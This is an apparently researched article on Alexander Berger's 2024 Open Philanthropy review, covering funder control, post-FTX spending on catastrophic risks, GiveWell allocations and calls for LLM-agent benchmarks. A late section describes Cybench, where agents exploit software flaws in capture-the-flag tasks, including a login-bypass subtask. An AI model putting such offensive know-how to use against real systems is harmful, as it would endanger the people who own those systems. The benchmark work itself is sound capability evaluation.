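# Alexander Berger's "Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024" for Open Philanthropy

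## What the review is and who makes the decisions

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that looks for worthwhile charitable grants and recommends them to wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Moskovitz co-founding Facebook. On 27 March 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, published *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Much of it concerns global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. Berger wanted to spend more on reducing these risks after another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed, but he thought Open Philanthropy first had to hire more people to make the grants.

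The review is part of a yearly series that goes back at least to March 2017 in Coefficient Giving's archive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, wrote the reviews alone until 2021 and jointly with Berger in 2022. Berger has written every one since, most recently in March 2026. His 2024 review is longer than the two before it. It covers the organisation's twelve programs, changes in its leadership, two turbulent years for its finances and the rethink of priorities that followed, and ends with mistakes and plans. The mistakes are acting too slowly on lead poisoning, not objecting to a grant to buy Wytham Abbey (an event space in Oxford), and hiring too slowly for work on catastrophic risks.

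Open Philanthropy was growing fast. In two years its staff had more than doubled to about 110, its annual giving had nearly doubled to more than $750 million, and it had added five program areas. Most of the growth in giving came in the first year. In the previous review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger put the total at roughly $400 million for 2021 and over $650 million for 2022. The three programs that Open Philanthropy launched in 2023, on global health research, public health policy and innovation policy, were all outside catastrophic risks.

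### Origins and structure

Berger writes that the organisation would turn seven, ten or thirteen in 2024, depending on how one counts. The earliest starting point is 2011, when GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had launched in 2007, set up GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving in any field. Tuna and Moskovitz became its partners. In a 2026 conversation with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said they did this instead of hiring their own foundation staff, and always intended other donors to use the research too. The partners renamed the project in 2014, partly to separate it from GiveWell's work on evidence-backed charities for the global poor, and it became legally independent on 1 June 2017.

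In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell because most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, and because he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable bets to damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. He and his colleagues set it up as a limited liability company, giving up a tax benefit so that staff could also recommend investments and contributions to groups without full charitable status. The company employs the researchers, while foundations such as Good Ventures make the grants. Its first board consisted of Hassenfeld, Berger, Karnofsky, Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the money, so they helped to oversee the organisation that advised them on spending it.

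By 2024 Open Philanthropy had divided its work into two parts. Global Health and Wellbeing had nine of the twelve programs, including global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Global Catastrophic Risks had the other three: one on AI, one on biosecurity and pandemics, and one on "capacity building", which pays for the training, mentoring and career advice that bring people into these fields. Berger and his colleagues called this second part "Longtermism" until 2023, when they dropped the name because they did not regard AI and biological risks as only long-term problems. Through 2022 about 70% of all funding had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and about 30% to Global Catastrophic Risks.

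### How it chooses causes

Open Philanthropy uses three tests to choose the fields it works in. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money others, especially other philanthropists, devote to the problem relative to its size. When few others give, the best projects are more likely to still need funding, and a dollar achieves more. Tractability is how much progress a funder's money can bring about. Berger looks for "some combination" of these, so a cause need not score well on all three. Open Philanthropy will enter a crowded field if the field is large enough.

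When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described the tests as proxies for its real aim of doing the most good per dollar, and illustrated them with lead poisoning. Lead contributes to around a million deaths a year. Before Open Philanthropy and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem. There was also evidence that it could be solved. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

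That kind of check is not possible for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe a small drop in the probability of a bioterror attack that never happens. For such causes, Coefficient Giving relies less on formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants. Its staff set intermediate goals, compare opportunities qualitatively and rank them. Because this leaves a good deal to judgment, it matters more who makes the decisions.

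### Who controls the money

The funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, have the final say. Berger reminds readers that Open Philanthropy recommends grants and does not "ultimately control" what happens to the couple's wealth. In the very early days, he recalls, the approval process for a grant was an email to Tuna. Later, staff made many decisions by themselves. Berger says there will now be a partial return to the earlier arrangement, because Tuna in particular wants to engage more. Some decisions that staff would recently have made alone will reflect the couple's views, though he expects the two to keep showing staff an "appropriate" degree of deference.

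This was rather vague for anyone who depended on the grants. When Berger shared the opening of the review on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, one reader asked him for concrete examples of the couple's influence. A large one occurred within three months.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and that, by default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking (under $40 million, based on the review's total for 2023) and less than 10% of any one focus area. No whole program closed. Good Ventures said it had overextended itself because it had not planned for the time and energy that each new cause would take from its leaders. It wanted to concentrate on strategies that those leaders felt more committed to. It added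 that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the work.

Berger explained what this meant for Open Philanthropy in a forum post of 14 June, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He apologised to the grantees, and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to see the change coming. Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, a field his staff had hoped to explore. Staff would also face a higher bar for grants likely to draw on the funders' limited attention. Berger called the heavy reliance on a single funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

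Neither organisation published a list of the dropped areas, as the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted later that year. Forum readers compiled a partial list that included wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds. A reply to Berger's post indicated that some of the affected work related to AI.

Moskovitz joined the discussion under Berger's post. He wrote that nearly every cause area took some of his energy, which he considered finite, and that he found it harder to give where he lacked conviction, as with insect welfare. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost some Open Philanthropy funding, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that the couple either did not think the work valuable or feared for their reputation. Moskovitz answered that he generally did think it valuable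 in expectation. He at first partly agreed about reputation, adding that the harm affected the whole movement and not just the couple, but then took some of this back because readers had misunderstood it.

The motives were probably mixed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. On either account, a grant could now fail even if staff estimated that it would do enough good per dollar, because the funders also had to be willing to stand behind it. Their willingness can change. In an update of 1 October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures had become open to funding work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy.

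Berger tried to reduce this dependence by bringing in more donors. Funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Berger. As part of the same effort, the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programs into funds that other donors can join. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same organisation. Good Ventures still supplied about 80% of the money in 2025, so the organisation's plans still depend on Tuna and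 Moskovitz's support.

### The change of chief executive

Berger had been sole chief executive for eight months when he published the review, having shared the post with Karnofsky since 2021. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky described Berger's promotion to co-chief executive as recognising an existing division of labour, in which Berger led most of the work on causes with verifiable results within present lifetimes while Karnofsky focused increasingly on the very long-run future.

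On 8 March 2023 Karnofsky went on leave to work directly on AI safety. He began with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that tests showed to be too dangerous. On 27 July, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that the change was permanent and that he would stay as Director of AI Strategy, working exclusively on AI. On 29 April 2024, a month after the review, Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky would continue his work on AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Berger credited him with leading Open Philanthropy to put much more weight on catastrophic risks than it had at first.

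Berger was responsible for expanding the catastrophic-risk work, but he came from the other half of the organisation. He had researched new causes, run the grants on US policy and then overseen all of Global Health and Wellbeing. In his 2025 letter he admits he was initially sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. When he became sole chief executive, he handed Global Health and Wellbeing to Emily Oehlsen. The catastrophic-risk half got its own interim managing director, Howie Lempel, only in early 2024, as Berger reported in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*. Lempel had led the organisation's first work on such risks ten years earlier, and he was still settling into the job when the review came out.

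### The AI work in the review

Open Philanthropy had funded work on the risks of advanced AI since 2015, when hardly any other grantmaker did. By the time of the review, this work had two branches. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. AI governance covers laws, standards, company policies and international agreements. The capacity-building program supported both branches by helping people enter the field. It also led the search for good projects among groups that had lost their FTX funding.

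Berger thinks Open Philanthropy's early start on AI risk proved useful in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a grantee, organised a widely reported statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other grantees contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit, the US executive order on AI and a first dialogue between American and Chinese scientists. Berger describes the role of Open Philanthropy's funding as "sometimes modest", but believes that without it fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers would have moved more slowly. This is a guess, and he labels it as his own opinion. He can show, however, that many of these grantees had worked on the problem for years before ChatGPT drew public attention to it.

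The same success brought complaints that one funder had too much influence over an important debate. Berger replied that such questions were fair, that he would like more funders to join in, and that the grantees disagreed profoundly among themselves. He cited two papers by grantees. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. In the other, researchers at the think tank RAND reported that current models did not increase the risk. The example shows a range of opinion about the danger, though all the groups involved relied on the same funder.

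The review contains little news about AI grants. Berger mentions two open calls for proposals, both already under way. One was for benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) to measure what LLM agents can do. These agents are large language models joined to software that lets them act, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. The other was for research on the current and future effects of language models on the world. He did not announce a call on AI governance, which came in July 2024 with *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* and invited proposals in six subject areas. A large call for technical safety research followed only in 2025. The review also gives no dollar figure for the AI program. Its commitments apply to catastrophic risks as a whole: to roughly double spending over the next few years if enough good grants could be found, to make between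 ten and fifteen hires, and to have Lempel draw up a strategy later in 2024.

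## Deciding how much to spend on catastrophic risks after FTX

The plan to double spending on catastrophic risks came out of an internal process that Open Philanthropy began at the end of 2022. Its staff had to recommend to Tuna and Moskovitz how to divide their money between Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) and Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR). The question had been less pressing in earlier years because, as Berger explained in the previous review, a shortage of good projects had been the main limit on GCR grants, so the two areas had rarely competed for money. By late 2022, there was less money and more projects needed it.

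### Two shocks

In 2022 Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost so much value. By the time Berger published the review in March 2024, the assets had regained about half of the loss, which put them at about three quarters of their level at the end of 2021. Moskovitz had been gradually moving his wealth out of Meta, so later swings in its share price would affect the assets less.

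The other shock was the collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022, which also ended the Future Fund. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX, but it had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars in these fields. Berger concedes that this prediction was badly wrong. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

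Open Philanthropy paused most new GCR commitments that month, though it honoured existing ones and still made some urgent grants. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. They could apply if some or all of their promised money had never arrived, or if they wanted to set what they had received aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how to treat requests to replace money set aside.

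During the pause, staff worked out a new bar for grants. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's GCR grants from the previous 18 months, plus some from FTX-linked funders, by rough value for money, and considered how far down the list they could afford to fund. They chose a level of spending that, if roughly doubled, would use up the capital in about 20 years. They estimated that 40% to 70% of Open Philanthropy's own GCR spending in those 18 months would have met the new bar. They lifted the pause early in 2023.

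The loss of the Future Fund led Open Philanthropy both to raise its bar for grants on catastrophic risks and to plan to spend more on them. Projects that the Future Fund would have supported now came to Open Philanthropy. With more good applicants for each dollar, it had to turn down some that it would once have accepted, and the weakest grant it still made was better than before.

### Why a higher bar cuts global health more

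Berger gives three arguments for shifting money towards catastrophic risks. The first starts from the fall in assets.

GHW states its bar as a multiple, where 1,000x means that each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes an ideal way to set the bar. A funder would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, rank them by good done per dollar, and fund them in order until the money ran out. The last grant funded would mark the bar. If the funder's assets shrank, the money would run out higher up the list and the bar would rise. Nobody can write such a list, so staff used a rough model, which put the bar at 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had raised it to slightly over 2,000x, which corresponds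 to buying a year of healthy life for about $50.

How much giving this removes depends on how many grants are just above the old bar. The two invented lists below each have five grants of $10 million, all of which pass a bar of 1,000x.

| Invented list | Scores of the five grants | Funded at 1,000x | Funded at 1,100x | Funded at 2,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 1,010x, 1,030x, 1,050x, 1,080x, 1,300x | $50 million | $10 million | nothing |
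| Spread out | 1,040x, 1,600x, 2,500x, 4,000x, 9,000x | $50 million | $40 million | $30 million |

Berger thinks GHW looks more like the clustered list. He thinks GCR grants are spread out, with some far above the bar and others, which Open Philanthropy does not fund, far below it. If assets fall, Open Philanthropy should therefore cut GHW spending more than GCR spending.

Berger and Favaloro first made this argument about a narrower comparison, between GiveWell's recommended charities and the rest of GHW. A charity that distributes bednets can spend another $10 million in a new area with slightly less malaria, so its score might fall only from 1,100x to 1,000x. A charity that researches malaria treatments may struggle to find enough specialists to hire, so its score might fall from 2,000x to 500x. GiveWell also has many other donors, who pay for most of its best opportunities, so an extra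 dollar from Open Philanthropy tends to go to a grant near the bar. Open Philanthropy therefore cut GHW's funding for GiveWell but not for research and advocacy.

The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence about GCR is thin. Nobody has measured how much good an AI safety grant does per dollar, so the claim that such grants vary widely rests on grantmakers' judgment. Grantmakers can also easily mistake their uncertainty about each grant for large differences between grants. And if about 45% of recent GCR spending failed the new bar, GCR giving was itself fairly sensitive to where the bar stood. It is hard to say how sensitive, because staff define the GCR bar by comparison with particular past grants, not by a number, so an outsider cannot tell how far it rose.

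### What the next dollar is worth

The argument from the loss of the Future Fund uses a simple model of diminishing returns, in which the total benefit from philanthropy in a field is k·log(F). Here F is the funding the field can expect, and k reflects how much good there is to do. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/F. If F falls from $40 billion to $20 billion (again, invented figures), the next dollar becomes twice as valuable. Open Philanthropy's estimate of F for catastrophic risks had fallen by more than half, so Berger concludes that the value of the next dollar had more than doubled.

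In the model, funders pay for the best projects first, so a loss of money leaves good ones unfunded. Open Philanthropy uses the logarithm as a default without clear data, and a steeper or flatter curve would give a different answer. The model also holds k fixed, though the FTX scandal could have lowered it, for example by putting talented people off the field. If k fell by a quarter while F halved, the next dollar would be worth only 50% more than before.

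Open Philanthropy also measured the drop in funding from a forecast, and most of the forecast money had never reached anyone. Compared with the years before Bankman-Fried became a donor, the field had not lost half its funding. The argument therefore gives Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more than it would have alongside a rich Future Fund, but a weaker reason to spend more than it did before the Future Fund existed. Even if a dollar for AI safety doubled in value, that doesn't show that it does more good than a dollar for bednets, since that depends on what each was worth to begin with.

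### The new prominence of AI

Berger finds the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT harder to interpret, and he assesses it by Open Philanthropy's three tests for a cause. On importance, he came to expect more transformative effects from AI, and therefore saw more value in avoiding bad ones. Some of his colleagues had already assumed rapid progress and changed their minds less. On tractability, he points to new legislation, high-level international meetings and the AI safety institutes founded by the US, UK and Japan. Policymakers would now consider ideas they would once have dismissed.

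The evidence that AI risk was neglected is mixed. It had become a common topic in the news, but Berger still saw little money for it from other philanthropists. The lack of other funders supports more grants as long as money is what the field lacks.

Open Philanthropy itself also drew attention. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also granted $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million that year to RAND.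 Fortune (2023) repeated the story within days and described the influence as covert. A week after Politico's article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of Washington's well-funded new AI policy groups had links to effective altruism.

Some critics disliked the message. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that one favoured remedy, a licence for companies building advanced AI, would entrench the market leaders.

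Others worried about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Karnofsky was married to its president, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance sat on its board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

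Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, that many grantees did not share its concerns, and that the rules in question would burden the largest companies most. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

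Berger replies in the review that grantees disagree with one another and that more funders would be welcome, which answers the complaint about a narrow message better than the one about money. On money, Moskovitz had told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gave a firmer answer in October 2026. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will now donate any equity it receives from investing in such companies to that charity, to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". This reduces the financial motive to favour a company but doesn't change the size of one funder's role in the debate.

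FTX had shown another danger in relying on a few large donors. A later forum essay, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, calls a single dominant funder a "single point of failure" and cites the damage from the FTX collapse. This worry partly conflicts with the argument from diminishing returns. When one big donor disappears, the remaining one can do more good per dollar by stepping in, but the field then depends on it even more. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later argued at length for bringing in other donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that they would help build a more effective coalition for this work.

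### The decision

Open Philanthropy ended the process planning to roughly double its GCR spending over the next few years. It would keep the higher bar, at least for the time being, rather than lower it to reach that target. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX era.

Berger estimated that the pool of GCR projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate it would double in about 1.7 years (log 2 divided by log 1.5), comfortably within "the next few years". At 25% a year it would take just over three years, which still fits. Berger noted early signs that growth was slowing. If it stopped, he would have to choose between lowering the bar and moving the money elsewhere, and he had not decided which.

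The 50% figure warrants some caution because it is Open Philanthropy's own estimate and partly reflects its earlier capacity-building grants, which help the field grow. More good projects also don't lead to more grants until someone has assessed them. In 2023, GCR giving had not yet risen much, and most of the expansion was in hiring.

On the GHW side, Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, the same level as in 2020. In 2021 the organization, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had tentatively planned $500 million for GiveWell in each of the next two years (Coefficient Giving, 2021). It planned to maintain or increase funding for its in-house GHW programs, which concentrated on research and policy, where staff expected more good per dollar but a higher risk of failure.

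### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy's grant for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, would not have met the GCR bar it set after FTX collapsed. Supporters had proposed the building as a permanent venue for workshops, retreats and conferences, which would save the cost and trouble of hiring private facilities. Open Philanthropy approved the grant when FTX was making huge commitments to the same community, money seemed plentiful, and it had lowered its bar. It agreed in advance with Effective Ventures, the charity responsible for the building, that it could ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough, and had asked for one by the time of the review. Effective Ventures was to use the proceeds for its running costs and other projects.

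Berger does not consider this a mistake in itself. He argues that if expected funding halves and none of a funder's old grants look worse, the funder was being too cautious before.

Berger regrets not objecting to the purchase at the time, when he was co-chief executive. He had judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, so he thought it was not his place to stop it. He had not foreseen that critics could mock the building as an "effective altruist castle", or that this would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Even a careful estimate of how much a venue saves on conference costs would have missed this harm. He now wants a higher bar for grants that could look extravagant and hurt a wider community, though he still wants to make big bets that might fail embarrassingly.

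### The return of money for GiveWell

The cut to GiveWell did not last. The table shows the main commitments and the GHW bar at the time, where Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving published it.

| Announced | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | GHW bar |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $350 million for 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x |
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | slightly over 2,000x |
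| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | about 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million | about 1,000x |
| November 2026 | a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 | no new figure |

GiveWell had not expected the support to continue beyond 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that by that December, Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023, and staff had revised how they convert GiveWell's estimates into their own units. The earlier case for the cut had rested partly on the old conversion, and the new one made GiveWell's grants look 44% better.

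The increase to $1 billion followed seven months later. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes it mainly to an expected large rise in future giving from Good Ventures and others. If many new donors will soon fund the best remaining opportunities, a dollar does more good now than it will later. Coefficient Giving halved its GHW bar, and the clustering argument now favoured GiveWell, because a lower bar admits many grants that had been just below the old one.

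Like the forecast that went wrong with FTX, this reasoning relies on future donations from people whose wealth is volatile. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the money may never arrive. In 2022, Open Philanthropy became less careful about what it funded because it expected billions, but a mistake this time would mean having spent too early on health programs with good evidence behind them.

In July, Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a one-off surge. Four months later, its GHW grantmaker Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced even larger sums for the next two years, including $2 billion for malaria. He said the increase was mainly because Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to spend faster. Grants take time to follow commitments. By the time of this announcement, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of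 GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

None of this came at the expense of AI funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which tracks donors in the field, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Choosing between the two halves was hard in 2023 because assets had shrunk, and it became easier once assets grew.

Berger wrote that he expected to revisit the division between GHW and GCR "before the end of 2026", but he did not promise to publish the result. In mid-November 2026, a page of Coefficient Giving's blog listed a post on the July increase for GiveWell but no review of the division. The July and November announcements explain why the organisation is spending faster and why GiveWell should receive so much of the GHW money, but they don't state what share of the total GHW and GCR should each receive.

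## Finding AI projects through open calls

To spend more on catastrophic risks without lowering its bar for funding, Open Philanthropy had to find more good projects. One way was a request for proposals, in which a funder publicly describes the work it wants and invites applications. The two requests in Berger's review, on benchmarks for LLM agents and on the effects of LLMs, had been open since 10 November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, the grantmaker behind both, presented them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) as a way to build scientific understanding of a technology that experts disagreed about.

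### What existing tests could not settle

Some experts expected LLM agents to outperform human professionals at nearly all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that the technology's abilities had been exaggerated and that it would change only a few sectors. In the benchmark call, which Coefficient Giving keeps on its website, Cotra and her colleagues argued that existing benchmarks could not show who was right. Most benchmarks tested chatbots on self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mostly used games or small errands, such as looking up a simple fact online. Even if an agent did all of these errands perfectly, people would still disagree about how close it was to doing an accountant's job.

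More scores of the same kind would not have helped much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who worried about AI and experts who did not made the same predictions about scores on well-known benchmarks, but disagreed about what those scores meant for the world.

Open Philanthropy looked for tests on which a high score should make sceptics take mass automation or catastrophe more seriously, and a low score should reassure people who feared imminent disaster. It was most interested in whether AI agents could replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

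### How Open Philanthropy judged a benchmark

Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million, including computing costs, over six months to two years. Anyone could apply. Each project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, such as a virtual computer or the internet. It also had to include results showing how at least one agent performed on those tasks.

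This ruled out proposals for better agents to run on existing benchmarks, and for tests in which a model only writes an answer. It also ruled out measuring a model's values, its fairness or how reliably it refuses harmful requests, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how well agents work when they do not refuse. Open Philanthropy also excluded projects to apply LLMs to good causes.

Among eligible projects, it gave priority to three properties:

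- **Construct validity** is how closely a test reflects the thing it is meant to measure, which here was the effect agents would soon have on the world. Tasks from real professions scored well. A game needed a special argument, since nobody knows what a given level of skill at chess implies about the economy.
- **Consequential tasks** are tasks that would matter a great deal if an agent could do them. The hardest ones in a benchmark should take a typical expert in a well-paid, fairly common profession at least a few hours. One extreme example was a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.
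- **A continuous scale** means that scores rise gradually as agents improve. On several older benchmarks, scores had jumped from below 10% to above 50% with little warning. Cotra and her colleagues admitted they were unsure how to prevent this, but suggested partial credit and a range of tasks from easy to very hard.

To get these properties, they would accept a benchmark that is expensive to run, needs human graders, gives different results on different runs, or contains only ten or twenty tasks.

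The second call was for broader research. Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* lists examples such as randomised trials of whether LLMs make workers more productive, surveys of users, interviews with companies, and expert forecasts. In one kind of forecast, experts would predict what would happen in the world if agents reached a certain benchmark score, which would have linked the two calls. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably reject more of the proposals for this call, because their value to its goals would vary more.

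### Cybench as an example

Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill that Open Philanthropy funded, illustrates the three priorities. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, where teams exploit software weaknesses to find a secret string called the flag. The agent being tested types a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, for up to 15 rounds. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not.

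Cybench's construct validity is fairly good. The tasks come from professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024, and some involve known flaws in real software. But each task usually tests only one skill. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, points out that a real attack chains together dozens of steps across several machines. An agent could therefore do well on Cybench but fail at a real attack.

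Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, so the hardest tasks are well above the threshold of a few hours. But the time a task takes is only a rough guide to how serious its consequences would be, and finding a planted flag harms nobody. Open Philanthropy later described Cybench as measuring a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. It does not directly test, for example, whether an agent can discover the most valuable unknown flaws in software.

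Cybench does best on the continuous scale. Its tasks vary in difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into subtasks that earn partial credit. One task is a website whose login asks for a one-time password. The agent must identify the file that leaks the username and password, the file that contains the flaw in the password check, the operator in the code that causes the flaw, and the type of input that gets past the check, and then find the flag. In one run, GPT-4o got four of the five right, including the flag, earning 0.8.

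The table gives the first results for three of the eight models tested. "With subtasks" counts only the final flag after the agent has worked through the earlier questions.

| Model | Flags found without help | Flags found with subtasks | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

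o1-preview solved fewer whole tasks than the other two models but earned the most partial credit, so pass-or-fail scoring alone would have hidden some of its ability. Without help, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, so in August 2024 models could still improve a great deal on Cybench.

### Whether better tests speed up dangerous AI

A good benchmark also gives developers a target and helps them find out which designs work, and impressive results can attract investors. Cotra therefore expected the calls to bring superhuman AI closer, which she considered harmful in itself, but she thought a shared understanding of what AI could do was more important. If dangerous systems were near, good tests could provide convincing evidence of it, and governments and companies could tie precautions to the results.

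Before going ahead, she checked whether her peers agreed, because she was worried about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten funders could each launch a risky project and nine of them think it harmful. The tenth can launch it anyway, so the most optimistic funder decides for everyone.

Cotra surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and asked them to respond by 8 September 2023. She tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy and the more pessimistic research groups. She gave them all one page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the projects she expected to fund. She mainly asked whether the calls would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else she could do with her time.

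Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favorable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Cotra concluded that she would not be overriding her field's judgment, and launched the calls.

The missing replies would not change that conclusion, since 25 of the 47 people would still have been in favour even if all 17 who did not answer had been opposed. The choice of people is a bigger weakness. They worked in a field that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money and were responding to a case written by the person who wanted to run the calls. One respondent was Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, whose organisation housed a team that built similar tests, though Cotra barred that team from applying.

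Two of the written answers are more useful than the totals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who chose "no idea", feared that tests would create a false sense of security. He also thought that even good tests might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous abilities. Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on how much the grants paid for research on agents themselves. For example, he would have opposed a $5 million training run but considered experiments costing less than about $1 million probably good.

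Habryka's condition became relevant in July 2024, when a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to two grants from the benchmark call. Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. It had also recommended $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an open-source software engineering agent. The critic saw the grants as paying people who advance AI capabilities, and asked whether the sums were reasonable when another group was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark.

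One commenter replied that "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, since some of that work could be very good and some very bad. He added that a funder can see fairly easily whether it got the benchmark it paid for. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because he suspected that most such projects are underwhelming. The sums seemed to him normal for academia, if a little high. Another commenter thought the money might be well spent if it drew around ten more academics into AI safety, but probably not if it drew only one.

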